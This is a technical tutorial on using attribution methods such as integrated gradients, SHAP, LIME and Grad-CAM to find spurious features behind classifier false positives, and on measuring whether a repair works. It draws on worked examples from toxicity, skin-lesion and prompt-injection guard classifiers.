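# Using attribution methods to find spurious features and reduce false positives in classifiers

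## False positives, spurious features and attribution scores

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Researchers designed most of them to explain single predictions, for example by showing which words led a filter to block a message, but engineers also use them for debugging. A classifier may produce false positives because its training data contained a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. Attribution scores on those false positives can point to the pattern, and an engineer can then try to remove it.

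### Counting errors

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, often a positive class (what the operator is looking for, such as toxic comments or network attacks) and a negative class (everything else). Most classifiers compute a score, typically a probability between 0 and 1, and compare it with a decision threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, a toxicity classifier flags a comment that scores 0.6 and passes one that scores 0.4.

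A false positive is a negative input that the classifier flags. A false negative is a positive input that it misses. For realistic proportions, take the toxicity classifier that Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In the training data 9.7% of comments were toxic. If the test data had the same share, their error figures come to roughly this for every 1,000 comments:

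| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 62 | 35 (false negatives) | 97 |
| Harmless | 10 (false positives) | 893 | 903 |
| Total | 72 | 928 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative inputs that the classifier flags, here 10 out of 903, or 1.1%. Recall is the share of truly positive inputs that it flags, here 62 out of 97, or 64%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are truly positive, here 62 out of 72, or 86%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 95.5%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90.3%.

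Papers do not all use these words in the same way. The column for false positives in Liu and Avci's results gives 0.010, which is a share of all comments and not of the harmless ones. (It adds up to one with the accuracy and the false-negative figure.)

How much a false-positive rate of 1.1% matters depends on how rare the positives are. Suppose we run the same classifier, with the same false-positive rate and recall, on a stream where one comment in 1,000 is toxic. For every 1,000 comments, it will flag about 11 harmless ones and catch the toxic one about two times in three, so precision drops to around 5%.

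Raising a classifier's decision threshold can lower its false-positive rate, but this usually increases false negatives and doesn't make the classifier any better at telling the two classes apart. A drop in false positives is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how recall changed.

### Spurious features

Liu and Avci's classifier gave the comment "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085, though neither is toxic. They trace the gap to the training data, where identity terms appeared in comments labeled toxic often enough that the network learned to associate the two.

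The word "gay" is a spurious feature here, meaning a property of the input that goes with the label in the training data but does not make the label true. Such a feature is hard to notice because relying on it works on data from the same source. In *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) point out that a model can look accurate for this reason and still fail to generalise.

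Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, showed how much held-out accuracy can overstate a classifier's ability to generalise. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The word "Posting", which belongs to the message header, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts but 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects, which is little better than chance. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the features that do not generalise, scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) and higher on the websites (69.0%), so choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have favoured the one that did worse on the websites.

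The problem with identity words persisted after the small networks of 2019. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited commercial content-moderation services and applied an attribution method to their mistakes. Words such as "gay" and "jews" were among those that pushed OpenAI's service towards flagging text that was not hate speech.

### Ways to compute an attribution score

An attribution score measures how much one part of an input raised or lowered the classifier's output. Most of the methods below compare the output on the real input with the output when some part is absent. A network cannot process an input with missing parts, so these methods have to substitute something for the absent part. When the substitute is a complete reference input, it is called the baseline. Gradient heatmaps, which come last, need no baseline because they measure how strongly the output responds to small changes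 to the real input. Below, f(x) is the classifier's output on input x, and x′ is the baseline.

Occlusion, the simplest method, masks one part of the input, runs the classifier again and records the change in output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". The method needs one run of the classifier per masked part. It can miss redundant evidence. If either of two words is enough to trigger a flag, masking one at a time doesn't change the output, so both words score zero.

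Integrated gradients starts from the gradient, which is the slope of the output as one input coordinate changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why the slope at the input itself is not enough. Take a function that climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the plain gradient gives the feature no credit, although the feature raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy is to average the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiply by the distance travelled:

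IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature gets its full credit of 1. The baseline is the input that x is compared with. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero embedding (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so one can check the computation by comparing the two. Using 20 to 300 points along the line usually brings the sum within 5%. For text, one adds up the scores of all the coordinates in a word's embedding. Liu and Avci did this for "I am gay" and found that "gay" received most of the score.

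Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Imagine the features entering a room in random order, and credit each with the change in output at the moment it enters. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. As a formula, with d features, S any set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) the output when only the features in S are known:

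φᵢ = Σ over S of ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook gives an example with flat prices. A model predicts €300,000 for a flat when the average prediction is €310,000. A nearby park might contribute +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the storey nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000. These contributions add up to the −€10,000 difference.

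Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into SHAP, now a common tool for both tabular data and text. They define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, so SHAP compares a prediction with an average over data rather than with one chosen input. Computing the values exactly requires every subset of features, which is about a million subsets for 20 features. Their Kernel SHAP method estimates the values from a sample of subsets, usually assuming that features are independent, though real features often are not.

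LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model around a single prediction. For a text, it makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, limited to perhaps ten words so that a person can read the result. The coefficients are the attribution scores, and "Posting" was found this way. Neither LIME nor Kernel SHAP needs access to the classifier's internals. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

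Gradient heatmaps are popular for images. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. The method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages it over each grid to get one weight per grid. It then takes the weighted sum of the grids and keeps only the positive values. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, but it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, far less computation than occlusion. On a classifier that sorted photographs into doctors and nurses, the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, which came from a search engine, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Accuracy on a more balanced test set was 82%, and rose to 90% after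 Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses to the training data.

### A linear example by hand

In a linear classifier, a feature's attribution score is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline. For example, a hypothetical toxicity classifier could have three features: the counts of insults, identity words and exclamation marks.

f = −2 + 3 × insults + 2 × identity words + 0.25 × exclamation marks

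The classifier flags a comment when f is above zero. The comment "I am gay!!" has no insults, one identity word and two exclamation marks, so f = −2 + 0 + 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the classifier wrongly flags it. The table shows attribution scores for the comment's features against two baselines: an empty comment, for which f = −2, and an average comment with 0.2 insults, 0.1 identity words and one exclamation mark, for which f = −0.95.

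| Feature | Weight | Value | Score against empty comment | Score against average comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Identity words | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sum | | | 2.5 | 1.45 |

Each sum equals the output on the comment minus the output on the baseline. The identity word ranks first in both columns. The lack of insults has no effect compared with an empty baseline, but lowers the output compared with the average comment. A poorly chosen baseline can even hide the feature responsible for the false positive. If the baseline is a comment that already contains one identity word, the identity word in "I am gay!!" scores 2 × (1 − 1) = 0.

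Occlusion and integrated gradients give exactly these numbers for a linear model if they use the same baseline. So does SHAP with the average comment as its baseline, provided the features are independent. The methods can disagree when features interact. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1), which can be read as a classifier that responds only when two words occur together. Against the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature one half. With the baseline (1, 0), integrated gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Occlusion against (0, 0) gives each feature 1, because removing either one brings the output to zero, so the scores add up to twice the output. All of these scores are computed correctly, and they differ because each combination of method and baseline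 defines a feature's contribution differently.

### What a score leaves open

An attribution score describes the model's output on one input. In methods that use a baseline, the score is relative to that baseline. Sarpong and Commey state that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask authors to report the baseline along with the scores. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, since a symptom's score in a diagnostic model is not evidence that the symptom causes the disease. Molnar's chapter warns against reading a Shapley value as a prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without the feature. A toxicity model retrained without the word "gay", for example, might shift that word's weight to "homosexual".

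No attribution method can show whether a feature is legitimate. In the linear example, the classifier gives insults a weight of 3 and identity words a weight of 2, but these weights don't show that detecting insults is the classifier's purpose and relying on identity words is a fault. Judging that takes knowledge of the task and is not always easy. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf under the insect also receives attribution, and the leaf is reasonable evidence for a butterfly even though it isn't part of one. Liu and Avci concede that an identity term can itself serve as an insult, so a classifier that ignores such terms will miss some abuse.

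Attribution scores help people see faults that they can recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, first without and then with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. This was an easy case because snow is visible, has a name and is plainly not part of a wolf.

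### The order of the work

Published procedures follow mostly the same steps. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes four: reveal the bias, build a representation of it, revise the model, and evaluate whether the spurious behaviour is gone. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) repeats a similar sequence until no further weaknesses appear.

To measure a fall in false positives, developers first need to hold out labelled data, fix the threshold, and record the false-positive rate and recall before anyone changes the classifier. They can then use attribution scores on the false positives to list features that may be spurious, and someone who knows the task can narrow the list. The remaining features still need testing, because a high attribution score is only a reason for suspicion. One small test is to change "I am gay" to "I am straight", which leaves the true label unchanged, and check whether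 the classifier's output changes.

The repair comes only after these steps, and it may change the training data, the features or the training objective. Liu and Avci changed the objective to penalise attribution on identity words, after which "I am gay" scored 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144. The last step is to rerun the original test, measuring recall as well as the false-positive rate, and to recheck the other suspected features, since a network that can no longer use one shortcut may come to rely on another.

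## Which errors a spurious feature causes, and how to measure a reduction

A spurious feature can cause false positives, false negatives or both, depending on which class it goes with in the training data. Splitting the test data into four groups, by true class and by whether the feature is present, shows where each kind of error occurs. The same split helps to judge a repair, because false positives can drop for reasons unrelated to the feature.

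### The four groups

A group is the set of examples that have the same class label and the same feature value, present or absent. If a classifier has learned to treat the feature as evidence for a class, the feature's value favors the correct class in two of the four groups and the incorrect class in the other two.

| Group | Feature goes with the positive class | Feature goes with the negative class |
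|---|---|---|
| Positive, feature present | Easier to catch | False negatives |
| Positive, feature absent | False negatives | Easier to catch |
| Negative, feature present | False positives | Easier to pass |
| Negative, feature absent | Easier to pass | False positives |

The comment "I am gay" belongs in the third row of the first column. A toxic comment that names no social group belongs in the second row. It has no identity word to raise its score, so the classifier is more likely to miss it.

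In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) measured false negatives and false positives in a tennis-racket detector, which they later repaired with edited training images. They had trained it on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which 99% of the pictures with a racket also contain a person. The detector found 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when nobody was. All its false positives were photographs of people.

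The false-positive side looks negligible at first, because the detector was right on 99.5% of the photographs with a person and no racket. But such photographs are common and rackets are rare. Using the shares of rackets (3%) and people (54%) in the dataset, the errors per 10,000 photographs come to roughly this:

| Group | Photographs | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 297 | 13.4% | 40 |
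| Racket, no person | 3 | 58.8% | 2 |
| Person, no racket | 5,103 | 0.5% | 26 |
| Neither | 4,597 | about 0% | 0 |

The third group accounts for almost 40% of all errors, which agrees with the share Plumb and colleagues give. The group with the worst accuracy accounts for two errors out of 68. On photographs like these, the detector's reliance on people causes far more false positives than missed rackets, though a collection with more photographs of rackets without people would change that.

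The second column of the first table is easy to get backwards. The standard example is a public archive of skin photographs, in which coloured calibration patches appear beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) write in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* that a network relying on the patch misses 68% of malignant cases when the patch is absent. That cannot be right, because the patch goes with the benign class. The study they cite, *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), found the reverse. The network caught 88.6% of 361 malignant lesions in the original, patch-free photographs. When the researchers pasted patches into the same photographs, it caught only 19.1%, because 69.5% of the images switched from malignant to benign. Le and colleagues,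 testing a different network, also measured lower accuracy on malignant images with a patch (37%) than on those without one (57%).

False positives in this case are benign lesions without a patch. When Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches in benign test images with computer-generated skin, the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 21.2%. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) likewise found that standard networks do worst on benign images without a patch. This is awkward for anyone debugging with heatmaps, since the feature behind these false positives isn't in them and there is no patch to highlight. The evidence is in the images that the network correctly passes, where the patch pushes the score down. (Scores against an average input can sometimes register an absence, as in the linear example.)

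A difference between groups is also an unreliable measure of how much the classifier relies on the feature. In the original test images, the false-positive rate was 0.1% on benign lesions with a patch and 46.3% on those without, but painting over the patches accounts for only 21 of those 46 points. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches occur more often beside lesions that are plainly benign, which would make that group easier for any classifier. After they retrained the network on images with the patches painted over, removing patches from test images barely changed the false-positive rate (from 0.1% to 0.7%), yet the network still flagged 41.4% of the benign lesions that had never had a patch. Comparing predictions on the same image with and without the feature avoids this problem. For the racket detector, Plumb and colleagues covered up the people in photographs that had both a person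 and a racket, and the prediction changed 63% of the time.

### Errors that a repair will leave behind

Some false positives are correct decisions scored against a wrong label, and training a classifier to agree with such labels would make it worse. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) examined 100 false positives from a detector built on an OpenAI model and attributed 46 to mistakes by the human labellers. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) judged the label doubtful in 40.9% of the errors it sampled from one dataset and 23.5% of those from another.

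Other cases are ambiguous. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) sampled 100 false positives from a filter for game chat and found only 25 that were clearly harmless. Another 21 mentioned racial groups in ways that were debatably toxic, and 12 used racial terms that did seem toxic in context. Attribution scores would probably point to the racial terms in many of these lines, and an engineer might conclude that the filter had a simple identity-word problem even though many of its flags were defensible.

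Removing a spurious feature does not fix errors caused by missing knowledge, missing context or inconsistent labels. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions failed on the same 526 of 9,815 test examples. Some of those examples had questionable labels, but others required knowing facts such as the length of a forearm. Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, found that missing context and inconsistent labels were among the main unsolved problems in classifying toxic comments.

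A badly set threshold also causes errors, and the remedy is to move it. The toxicity classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) made 118 false positives and 120 false negatives on 4,000 comments. Because there were nearly twelve harmless comments for every toxic one, it flagged only 3.2% of the harmless comments but missed 38% of the toxic ones. The paper nevertheless takes the similar counts as a sign that the model does not lean towards either error. If 118 false positives are too many for the operator, a higher threshold is the first thing to try.

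Before any repair, it is worth counting how many false positives contain the suspected feature. *Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) did this by hand for an offensive-language detector and, excluding rhetorical questions, found swear words in 28% of the false positives. Correcting the detector's overreaction to swear words would therefore remove at most about 28% of its false positives, and would reach that figure only if the swear word caused the error in every case.

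### From one group to the total

Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 harmless inputs. It wrongly flags 40% of those that contain the spurious feature and 1% of the rest. A repair then brings the 40% down to 1%. How much this helps overall depends on how common the feature is:

| Harmless inputs with the feature | False positives before | False positives after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 + 99.5 ≈ 120 | 100 | 16% |
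| 5% | 200 + 95 = 295 | 100 | 66% |
| 100% | 4,000 | 100 | 97.5% |

Write q for the share of harmless inputs that contain the feature, a for the false-positive rate on those inputs and b for the rate on the rest. The overall false-positive rate is qa + (1 − q)b. A repair that lowers a to b therefore removes this fraction of all false positives:

q(a − b) / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The last row of the table describes a challenge set, a test set of negative inputs that all contain the suspected feature. One example is NotInject, from *InjecGuard* (2024), which tests guard models that screen prompts for injection attacks, text written to override a language model's instructions. Every prompt in NotInject is harmless but contains words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Every open-source guard model in the study flagged at least 40% of the prompts. Researchers have built a similar set for hate speech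 from New York Times sentences that mention social groups.

Challenge sets are good at exposing reliance on a feature because they contain many examples of a case that ordinary test data may barely cover. They overstate the everyday gain from a repair because, as the table shows, q is much lower than 100% in ordinary traffic. Their makers also decide how hard the examples are. NotInject has prompts with one, two or three trigger words, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model Granite had a false-positive rate of 1.8% with one trigger word and 10.6% with three. To predict the everyday effect, an operator needs an estimate of q from real traffic and ideally a false-positive rate measured on real inputs with the feature.

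A challenge set contains no positives, so a guard that never flagged anything would score perfectly on it. *InjecGuard* therefore reports accuracy separately for attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject.

### Comparing classifiers at equal recall

Retraining usually shifts a classifier's scores, so the same threshold may be stricter or looser than before. On the full set of skin photographs, Nauta and colleagues' retraining lowered the false-positive rate from 25.0% to 22.5%, with the threshold at 0.4 both times, but recall also fell, from 90.2% to 86.8%. A slightly higher threshold on the original network might have given the same result without retraining. To check, one would lower the retrained network's threshold until it again caught 90.2% of the cancers, then compare the false-positive rates.

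*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) shows how much of a reported improvement can come from this effect. Seo and Han took trained classifiers and multiplied each class's score by a constant before choosing the class with the highest score. With two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold, so doubling the positive score lowers it from one half to one third. They picked the constants on validation data to maximise worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. The table gives worst-group accuracy for celebrity photographs (CelebA) and online comments (CivilComments). JTT retrains with extra weight on the examples a first model got wrong, and Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

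| Training method | CelebA, original | CelebA, rescaled | CivilComments, original | CivilComments, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.5% | 82.8% | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| JTT | 75.1% | 82.9% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 89.7% | 67.7% | 68.8% |

JTT's 41-point lead over ordinary training disappears after rescaling. Group DRO, which requires a group label for each training example, keeps a lead of about 7 points on the photographs and 3 on the comments. So part of Group DRO's advantage does not come from the threshold, but that part is much smaller than its original lead.

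A fair comparison means choosing a threshold for each classifier on validation data so that both reach the same recall, then measuring their false-positive rates on test data. If no particular level of recall matters most, one can compare across the whole range. Plumb and colleagues, for example, average the differences between groups over all levels of recall.

Overall recall can stay level while recall falls on positives that contain the spurious feature. For example, a toxicity filter that no longer reacts to identity words may miss more of the abuse that contains them but catch more abuse elsewhere. Measuring recall separately on positives with and without the feature would reveal this. The difference between groups is not enough on its own because, as Plumb and colleagues point out, a method could bring it to zero by reducing accuracy on the easier groups.

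### Sampling error

Challenge sets are often small. If a classifier flags a share p of n harmless test inputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

NotInject has 339 prompts. If a guard flags 40% of them, the margin of error is 5.2 percentage points, so its true rate on prompts of this kind could be anywhere from about 35% to 45%. A drop to 1% after a repair would be far outside that margin, but a drop to 36% would be within it.

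The formula is unreliable near zero. If a classifier makes no errors on n inputs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the paper's own LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the NotInject prompts, so their true false-positive rates could be up to 0.9%. The paper also describes several guards as growing more defensive as the number of trigger words increases, but there are only 113 prompts for each number. Granite went from 2 false positives to 12, which would be unusual by chance. Qwen3Guard went from none to 4, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight even if the number of trigger words made no difference.

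Everyday test data, by contrast, may include plenty of inputs but few that contain the feature. In the 0.5% case above, the repair reduces false positives from about 120 to 100 in 10,000. If the two counts came from separate samples, chance could easily produce a difference of 20. Running both classifiers on the same inputs is much more sensitive, because one can look only at the inputs on which they disagree. If 20 false positives disappear and no new ones appear, chance is not a plausible explanation.

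Retraining rarely gives such a tidy result, though, because it also changes decisions unrelated to the feature. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models whose overall accuracies were all within 1.2 points of each other, yet any two of them disagreed on an average of 6.9% of the test examples. A fall of 20 false positives is hard to see among changes on that scale. A challenge set is then the better way to show that the model no longer relies on the feature, and the formula with q estimates the gain on everyday data.

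### Controls

Retraining alone can produce a large drop in false positives at equal recall, so the first control is to retrain the classifier without the repair. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence uses the same words as the first but doesn't follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. If "follows" is the positive class, the false-positive rate ranged from 100% down to 34%. Someone who trained one model, applied a repair that did nothing and trained another could have reported a fall of 66 points. To rule this out, developers need several training runs with the repair and several without, with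 the same amount of additional training in each.

A second control is to delete the feature from the training data and retrain, as Nauta and colleagues did by painting over patches. This required masks of the patches but no attribution scores. If deletion lowers false positives as much as a more elaborate method at the same recall, there is little reason to use the other method. The test should include inputs that still contain the feature, because a network that has never seen it has not learned to ignore it. When the researchers pasted patches into malignant images, their retrained network still switched 33.5% of them to benign, and recall fell from 83.9% to 51.2%.

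The third control is for methods that train a classifier to use or ignore specified parts of the input. It repeats the training with the wrong parts specified. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, applied it to visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Such models often guess from the wording of the question, which works badly in this study because the common answers in the test set differ from those in the training set. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy by making the model's answers more sensitive, as measured by gradients, to image regions that people had marked as relevant. Shrestha and colleagues retrained models with both methods, first inverting the human importance scores so that the irrelevant regions counted most, and then using random scores.

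| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions people marked as relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

All the versions beat the original model, and they did not differ significantly from one another, even though their guidance differed. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training term worked by loosening the model's fit to the training data, including its reliance on guessing from the question. They tested this with a cruder term that ignores the image regions and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. When they applied it to a fixed 1% of the data, accuracy reached 48.9%. On a second dataset, where the usual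 guesses still worked, the models with human guidance were less accurate than the original (61.3% against 64.4%).

With human guidance, HINT and SCR based their correct answers on relevant regions more often than the other versions did, but still only 30% of the time for HINT and 20% for SCR. Their accuracy was no higher than that of the other versions.

For a toxicity classifier, the equivalent would be to penalise attribution on randomly chosen words instead of identity words, which requires changing only the word list. If false positives fall by the same amount, the reduction did not depend on choosing identity words.

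*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) passes this test. It combines several training terms based on human guidance, including one that lowers attribution on unimportant regions and one that trains the model to give an uncertain answer when only those regions are visible. Accuracy improved, by up to 4.7 points on test data that differed from the training data, but not when the guidance was random.

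Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of how well a model uses the right parts of the input predict its accuracy on new data. They computed several such measures, including whether predictions stay the same when unimportant regions change. None predicted accuracy on the shifted test data better than ordinary accuracy did. Developers therefore still have to count false positives after a repair, because a lower attribution score on the spurious feature is weak evidence that the number has fallen.

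## Drawing up a list of suspected features from attribution scores

Explaining one false positive rarely shows which feature is at fault. A word with a high score in a single comment may be there by coincidence, and a heatmap can look reasonable even when the classifier has a serious fault. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this happens because many inputs do not contain the spurious feature, so their explanations cannot show it. Developers therefore explain many inputs and look for features that recur.

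### Averaging scores over many errors

The first step is to compute attribution scores for the false positives in the held-out data and for a sample of true negatives. One then averages the scores for each word in text data or each column in tabular data.

Suppose a toxicity classifier produces 200 false positives, and we compute attribution scores for those and for 2,000 harmless comments that it passed. The numbers below are invented, and "Brindle" is a surname that occurs in one comment.

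| Word | Share of false positives with the word | Mean score where it occurs | Score per false positive | Score per correct negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 20% | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.002 |
| stupid | 15% | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.001 |
| you | 60% | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Brindle | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0 |

The score per false positive is the share times the mean score. Ranking words by their mean score alone would put the surname first because of one comment. The score per false positive corrects this but still makes "you" look fairly important. Subtracting the score per correct negative cuts the score for "you" from 0.030 to 0.010. That leaves "gay" and "stupid" with nearly equal scores, so a person still has to decide which of them is spurious.

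These averages should keep their signs. Studies of tabular data often average absolute values instead, as Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) do in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*. That shows how much a model uses each column, but not whether the column raises or lowers the output. A column that lowered the output on every false positive would rank high even though it caused none of the errors.

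### Comparing scores across datasets

A second dataset for the same task can help sort spurious features from genuine ones. "Spielberg" may help predict whether a film review is positive, but it is useless for restaurant reviews, whereas "great" works for both. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) turns this comparison into a procedure for sentiment classifiers built on BERT.

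They first rank all words by importance. Their scores come from BERT's attention weights, which describe how strongly the network draws on each word when it forms the summary that it classifies. Integrated gradients gave similar results. Because rare words can get high scores by accident, they subtract a penalty from the logarithm of a word's average importance I:

adjusted importance = log I − λ / log(1 + c)

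Here c is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms and λ = 4, a word that occurs once loses 5.8 from its score and a word that occurs 100 times loses 0.9. The top 50 words at λ = 4 and at λ = 10 had only 56% in common, so several values are worth trying, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to λ.

Next, they run the same classifier on a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to between 0 and 1, and subtract the second set from the first. If "Spielberg" scored 0.9 on film reviews and 0.2 on restaurant reviews, the difference of 0.7 would put it near the top of the list. "Great" might score 0.95 and 0.90, and the difference of 0.05 would keep it off the list.

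Legitimate words that are specific to one subject also remain after the subtraction, such as "delicious", which matters in restaurant reviews but hardly ever appears in film reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore added a third step, in which they replaced each remaining word with synonyms and removed it from the list if the classifier's accuracy barely changed. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive, so "bread" stayed on the list.

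To check the result, three paid annotators read each word in several sentences and judged whether it determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words after each step that the annotators judged spurious.

| Reviews | Ranking only | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

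The choice of second dataset probably explains much of the difference between rows. Wang and colleagues compared film reviews with Yelp reviews, which have very different vocabularies, so many legitimate words differed in importance. When they compared kitchen products with electronics from the same shop, the words that differed were mostly brand and product names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex".

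These percentages don't show how many spurious words the method missed. A separate test on biographies of surgeons and physicians gives some idea. Earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that a classifier would learn to rely on gendered words, and had listed those words, 12 in all. The method placed six of them in its top ten and nine in its top 50.

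A word that is spurious in both datasets will look legitimate. If identity words appear mainly in abusive comments in two collections of online comments, those words will be important in both, and the subtraction will remove them from the list of suspects. The second dataset needs to come from a source where the suspected pattern is unlikely to hold.

Counting how often a feature occurs in each dataset takes less computation than comparing scores. Hakim and colleagues trained intrusion detectors for industrial networks and replaced exact port numbers, a known shortcut, with four broad categories. SHAP scores on 200 test inputs showed that the detectors then relied on the categories. The coarser feature was still a shortcut, since the most influential category was 96 times as common in attacks on the training network as in attacks on a second network, and 435 times as common as in attacks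 on a third. The third dataset summarises connections while the other two record packets, which may explain some of the larger figure.

### Grouping heatmaps by strategy

Averaging is less useful for photographs, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, sort heatmaps into groups instead, on the assumption that similar heatmaps reflect similar ways of reaching a decision. They call the method Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It works as follows:

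1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the classifier's output and works backwards. Each neuron divides its score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixel scores at the end add up to the output.
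2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small grid, here 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the scores within each cell. This makes the comparison faster and less sensitive to small differences.
3. Link each heatmap to its k most similar ones, with k set to the logarithm of the number of images (about 6 for 400 images).
4. Estimate how many groups the links form. Let W be a table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and D a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal. The matrix L = D − W has exactly as many zero eigenvalues as there are groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so one looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a rescaled version of L so that they can compare classes of different sizes.)
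5. Assign each heatmap to a group with a standard clustering algorithm and look at examples from each group.

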